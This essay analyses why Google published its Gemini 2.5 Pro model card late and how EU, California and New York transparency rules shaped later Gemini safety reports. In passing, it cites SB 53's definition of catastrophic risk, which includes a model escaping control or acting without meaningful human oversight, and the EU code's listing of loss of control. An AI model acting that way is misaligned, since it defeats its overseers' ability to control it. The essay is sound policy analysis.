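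Anthropic competed with Google and OpenAI for many of the same customers and still published its cards on time, so competition alone did not make a late card unavoidable. OpenAI had published cards alongside other models, but it was late with the one for Deep Research and then declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider that a frontier model. It faced much the same competition each time, so its decisions seem to have depended more on how it classified the product. Google did something similar when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

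The dates can't show how Anthropic managed it. Its staff may have started writing earlier, had fewer departments to satisfy, or held back a finished model until the document was ready. Only the last of these would mean that Anthropic gave up time against its competitors for the sake of transparency. The dates also don't show that the companies were under equal pressure. Google, unlike Anthropic, had an enormous search business to defend. A document published on launch day could also be based on rushed tests, one of the LessWrong critic's worries about strict deadlines.

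All of these models came out during the race, so we also can't tell from the comparison what Google would have done without it. Google might have published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on time in a calmer year. But when it released its next flagship, Gemini 3, in November 2025, competition was so intense that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman (2025) reported that Altman promised staff a new model the following week that would beat Gemini 3. Google published its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro in the same month as the model. The race had not slowed since April, so something else at Google must have changed.

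## Which explanation fits the evidence?

Knowing why the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late would help explain what changed at Google between April and November 2025. There are at least five plausible reasons, and they overlap. For example, a company may have no routine for publishing cards because its leaders never asked for one, and the leaders may never have asked because the promise had no date.

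### Five explanations and what they predict

Perhaps Hassabis wanted the card out on launch day and Pichai, or somebody close to Pichai, overruled him. If so, some trace of the argument should have surfaced by now in a leak, an interview or a remark to Hassabis's biographer. The documents should also have got worse once Hassabis stopped running the unit.

Hassabis may instead have cared more about testing than publishing. If so, Google would have tested the model properly before launch, shown it to outsiders, and written up the results when someone had time.

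Another possible explanation is that Hassabis saw the problem and accepted it to keep pace with OpenAI. If so, we would expect the safety documents to be late for models that put Google ahead of its competitors, and prompt for models that make little difference to the competition.

The other two explanations hardly involve Hassabis. If the promises were too loose to bind anyone, we would expect Google and other companies that made the same promises to have kept the ones with dates and fallen behind on the rest. If Google simply had no reliable process for producing the documents, cards would be late for minor models as well as flagships, and several might appear at once when someone cleared the backlog. Publication would then become more timely across the whole range after someone set up a routine.

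| Explanation | Main prediction | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai or others overruled Hassabis | Signs of a dispute, and worse documents after Hassabis left | No public sign of a dispute; Gemini 4 Argon had the fullest report so far | Poor |
| Hassabis valued testing more than publishing | Thorough tests before launch, results later | Routine tests came first, but the UK institute got the model after release and Google has not dated its dangerous-capability tests | Fair |
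| Hassabis accepted delay to keep pace | Late documents only where the race was close | Gemini 2.5 Pro fits; Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro do not | Fair at best |
| The promises were too loose | Google meets dated promises and is late on undated ones | Google published its framework in time and the model card late; Anthropic published on launch day anyway | Good, but incomplete |
| Google had no reliable process | Lateness across the range, then improvement across the range | Three cards dated within a week in April 2025; launch-day cards even for cheap models in 2026 | Good |

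All five explanations predict a late card, so the 22-day delay doesn't help to choose between them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the finished product without a card, is more useful because Pichai had no obvious reason to overrule anyone about its documentation. Either a missing routine or a promise that covered only the most advanced models easily explains why it had no card.

The Seoul text set a deadline for safety frameworks but none for reports on particular models. Google met the framework deadline and was late with model reports, whose due date it could dispute. But Anthropic had made the same promises and published on launch day, so the missing deadline can't by itself explain Google's delay.

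Much of the remaining evidence fits several explanations equally well. Hassabis has said almost nothing about model cards, perhaps because he cared more about tests, never noticed the problem, or lost the argument and kept quiet about it. The "experimental" label could have been a way to launch sooner, a way around a vague promise, or an excuse that someone came up with after reporters called.

On balance, the undated promise and the lack of a routine explain the most. Hassabis's lack of interest in publication is a likely reason nobody set up a routine sooner. The race probably explains the missing results on dangerous capabilities better than it explains the missing card. The idea that someone overruled Hassabis has the least evidence, though an argument between two executives could easily stay private.

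If loose promises caused much of the delay, binding rules with deadlines should help. Google now faces such rules in Europe and California, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

### What Google must write, publish and hand over

None of these rules applied when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. The earliest were the EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models. They began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began exactly a year later.

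The EU also has a code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Google as a signatory, without the restriction noted for xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The Decoder reported that Google also objected to demands to disclose trade secrets.

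Most of what Google has to write for the EU goes to officials. Under the Act, a developer must keep technical documentation on each model, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public is entitled to a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, the developer must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code's safety chapter adds a full report on each of these models, which the AI Office should normally have by the time the model reaches the European market. Companies publish a summary of that report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore fully satisfy the AI Office while publishing very little.

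California's law is much closer to what the parliamentarians asked for. The state enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a month after their letter, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so being a subsidiary wouldn't exempt Google DeepMind.

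Before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same moment, the developer has to publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to follow its own safety framework

A catastrophic risk here means a material risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

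This settles several of the arguments about Seoul by setting a deadline, applying the duty to each model, and requiring the company to cover outside testing in what it publishes at launch. The thin card of 16 April 2025 would not have been enough even if Google had published it on launch day, though the longer version of 28 April came much closer.

SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That is stricter than the Seoul exemption, which let a company leave things out without telling anyone.

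Other information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These requirements are the most important part of the act for anyone who worries mainly about internal deployment, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will never see most of them. California will publish only an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

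The act also protects employees who work on these risks. The company must give them an anonymous way to report violations internally, and its officers and directors normally have to see the reports at least once a quarter. If an employee complained about a missing model card today, the company's leaders would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them.

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That amount is trivial for Google, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more. EU fines can be much larger because they scale with worldwide turnover.

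As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely tracks California's SB 53, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It cannot explain anything Google did in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One difference from the Californian law is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write rules as well as enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, so the details may still change. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according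 to Davis Polk.

| Rules | What the public gets | What goes to officials | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety reports where necessary | Technical documentation on request, full safety reports, serious incidents | Obligations from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model by the day of deployment | Assessments of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
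| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and other documents on managing risk | Disclosure filings, safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |

### Does a limited release count?

Google's defense in 2025 depended on the word "experimental", so it matters how these laws treat a release the company considers provisional. SB 53 does not distinguish between release stages. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

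Google might have tried to use that exception in March 2025, since Tulsee Doshi said the company was collecting feedback. But the argument would have been weak, because nearly every software company collects feedback from its customers.

In Europe, the AI Act applies once a company places a model on the market. It covers models supplied for use in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for them, so giving free access to an experimental model would not exempt Google. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but it is less clear how that exclusion applies to a model shared with a few hundred invited partners.

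Argon is a good example of the difficulty. Google began giving it to members of the Fairwind Program on 30 September 2026, 13 days before opening it to everyone. The group was larger than "invited partners" suggests. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that more than 650 organizations had joined the program, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and that members got a version without the guardrails on cyberattacks.

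If those organizations wanted Argon mainly to defend their systems, then under California's SB 53 Google deployed the model on 30 September and had to publish a report that day. Google may already have published a model card by then. If it hadn't, the documentation was 13 days late under SB 53, even though ordinary users got it the same day they got the model. Google could reply that it was still strengthening its safeguards and gave early access mainly to evaluate the model. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when 650 organizations have access than it would be with six.

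Carbon is a more serious case. When Google announced it, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192*, a weekly newsletter, that it "largely invalidates" his recent review of Argon's safety documents, because Carbon looked like a large leap over a model only two weeks old. Carbon became available to everyone on 10 November, but on 23 November Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon.

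An index can lag behind the documents it lists, and Google may have published the cards elsewhere on its website. But if Google had published no safety report on Carbon by 10 November, and the model is above the computing threshold, then Google probably broke a law this time. A failure to publish would also count against the idea that Google now has a reliable process.

### Before and after August 2026

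The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, Hassabis handed over to Kavukcuoglu on 5 August, and that autumn Google released Argon with its fullest safety report so far. This timing alone does not show that the law worked or that Kavukcuoglu is better than Hassabis at getting documents out.

| Release | Head of the unit | Rules in force | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Hassabis | None of these | Card after 22 days, dangerous-capability results after 34 |
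| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Hassabis | EU obligations, not yet enforceable | Card and full report in the same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | Hassabis | EU obligations and SB 53 | Card in February, no full report listed by mid-April |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Hassabis | EU obligations and SB 53 | Card dated 19 May |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | SB 53 and enforceable EU obligations | Card dated launch day |
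| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | SB 53 and enforceable EU obligations | Card dated launch day, full report that month |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | SB 53 and enforceable EU obligations | No card in the index 13 days after launch |

Some evidence suggests that the law shaped Argon's documents. Google called the long document for Gemini 3 Pro a "Frontier Safety Framework Report", while Argon's is a "Safety & Security Report", almost the name used in the EU code. The code lists four risks for companies to examine in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Those are the four main risk assessments in the contents list from Google DeepMind. The Gemini 3 Pro report had treated machine learning research as a separate area and misalignment as exploratory. However, companies' existing practices could have partly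 shaped the code, because the experts who wrote it could draw on them.

But the law doesn't fully explain the report. California requires only summaries, and the EU code lets a company share the full version with only the AI Office. Google published more than 90 pages. Even if that was a shortened version, Google told the public more than it apparently had to.

The new leadership is a weaker explanation. Kavukcuoglu announced both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Argon, yet the first had no card for three weeks and the second had one on the day. Gemini 4 was also not entirely his project as head of the unit. Hassabis had already written of "great progress" on it in his handover message, eight weeks before Google announced Argon, and he stayed on as an adviser. In his own handover message, Pichai told staff that they had to "accelerate all this work", which doesn't suggest that the new head had orders to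 slow down for safety documents.

Earlier criticism may also have had an effect. After the bad press over Gemini 2.5 Pro, anyone planning the next flagship launch could predict what reporters would ask. This explanation is hard to test because staff trying to avoid criticism would act much the same as staff trying to obey the law. In either case, they would prepare the card early, mention the outside testers and get everything approved before launch day.

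The danger of the model itself may partly explain the report's length. Argon was far more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google considered it risky enough to give to security teams first. A more dangerous model needs more tests, which make for a longer report. But if danger were the main reason, the chapter on cyberattacks would probably be among the longest, since that was the risk behind the staged release. It takes up about seven pages, compared with 12 on weapons and 15 on manipulation. Page counts are a crude measure, and Google may have left out cyber details that would help attackers. A separate chapter also covers its tests of safeguards against cyberattacks. Still, the report is spread over the EU's list of risks more than it is concentrated on the danger Google seemed most worried about.

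All these pressures pushed in the same direction within a few months, so one company's record can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require cases where one pressure was present and another absent. Only three days passed between the start of EU enforcement and the handover, so there was no flagship release in between to compare.

Comparing Google with other companies would help a little. Anthropic and OpenAI had to follow the same laws but were not affected by Hassabis's departure. If their documents improved as much as Google's over the same period, Google DeepMind's change of leadership was probably not the cause. But Anthropic had little room to improve, because it was already publishing long reports on launch day in early 2025. All three companies were also releasing more dangerous models, so the comparison might rule out Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis as the explanation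 without showing whether the laws or the danger mattered more.

Google's earlier changes are more informative. It published its documents for Gemini 3 Pro faster than before in November 2025, nine months before the handover and before anyone could enforce the EU rules. That improvement therefore required neither a new leader nor the threat of an EU fine. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the first of four cheaper Flash models that Google released in quick succession, came out on 19 May 2026, and its card has the same date. So Google was already publishing on launch day before Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis.

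The law is harder to rule out, because companies prepare for laws before they can be punished under them. By November 2025, the EU's obligations formally applied and California had enacted SB 53. The card for Deep Think is dated 1 August 2025, the day before the EU obligations began, though that may be a coincidence. Only the improvements of spring 2025, the longer card and the technical report, came well before any of these duties applied. Google may have been finishing late work then, since it had already promised to publish that information, but critics had also been complaining for weeks. The AI Act dates from 2024, so Google's lawyers already knew that spring that legal duties were coming.

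Not everything improved after the handover. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight days later, refers readers to the previous model's card for acceptable uses and more on limitations. This is a reasonable way to save work when two models are nearly the same, but readers have to open a second document to learn which uses Google DeepMind considers unsuitable, which is the kind of information model cards were invented to provide.

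### Did Hassabis's views make a difference?

The best case that Hassabis cared about safety starts with the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind published it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments required such a framework, and updated it three times while he was in charge. Without it, there might have been no alert threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass and no warning about cyberattacks, even a late one. Hassabis's unit also had a large safety team and a council on AGI risk led by his co-founder. All of this is expensive to maintain and brings in no revenue, so a company would be less likely to keep it up if its leader didn't care about it.

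Under SB 53, California can now penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, and then made them compulsory. So the framework that Google DeepMind wrote for itself under Hassabis is now partly enforceable against Google, which is more than he achieved in years of negotiating for legal independence. As far as anyone knows, he did not plan this. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the weakening would at least be visible.

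One can also argue that Argon's report is really Hassabis's work. Kavukcuoglu inherited the framework, the testers and their methods, which nobody could have put together in eight weeks. On this view, the best safety documents Google has published came out after Hassabis left, but they depended on what he had set up.

The best argument against his influence is that other companies did much the same without him. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies like the framework in 2023. Google promised in Seoul to publish a framework within nine months, so it would have had to produce one even if nobody at DeepMind had already thought of it. Signing the EU code doesn't distinguish Google either. The Commission also lists Amazon, IBM and Microsoft as signatories, and their chief executives are not known for warning about extinction from AI.

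The late card also counts against Hassabis, because getting it published on time would have been the easiest test of his influence, and there is no evidence that he tried. The documents improved after critics complained and legislators acted, and each improvement has at least one explanation that doesn't involve him. By then he had also dropped his old objection to military work, so his stated views were not a very reliable guide to what Google would do.

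The case that Hassabis influenced testing is stronger than the case that he influenced publishing. The framework, the safety team and the decision to hold back Deep Think, whoever made it, all concern what Google finds out before it releases a model. A company run by someone indifferent to AGI might well have had a thinner framework and fewer people to carry it out, though it is impossible to know how much thinner. There is very little sign that Hassabis affected when the public learned the results, and given what he has said over the years, he may not have been trying to.
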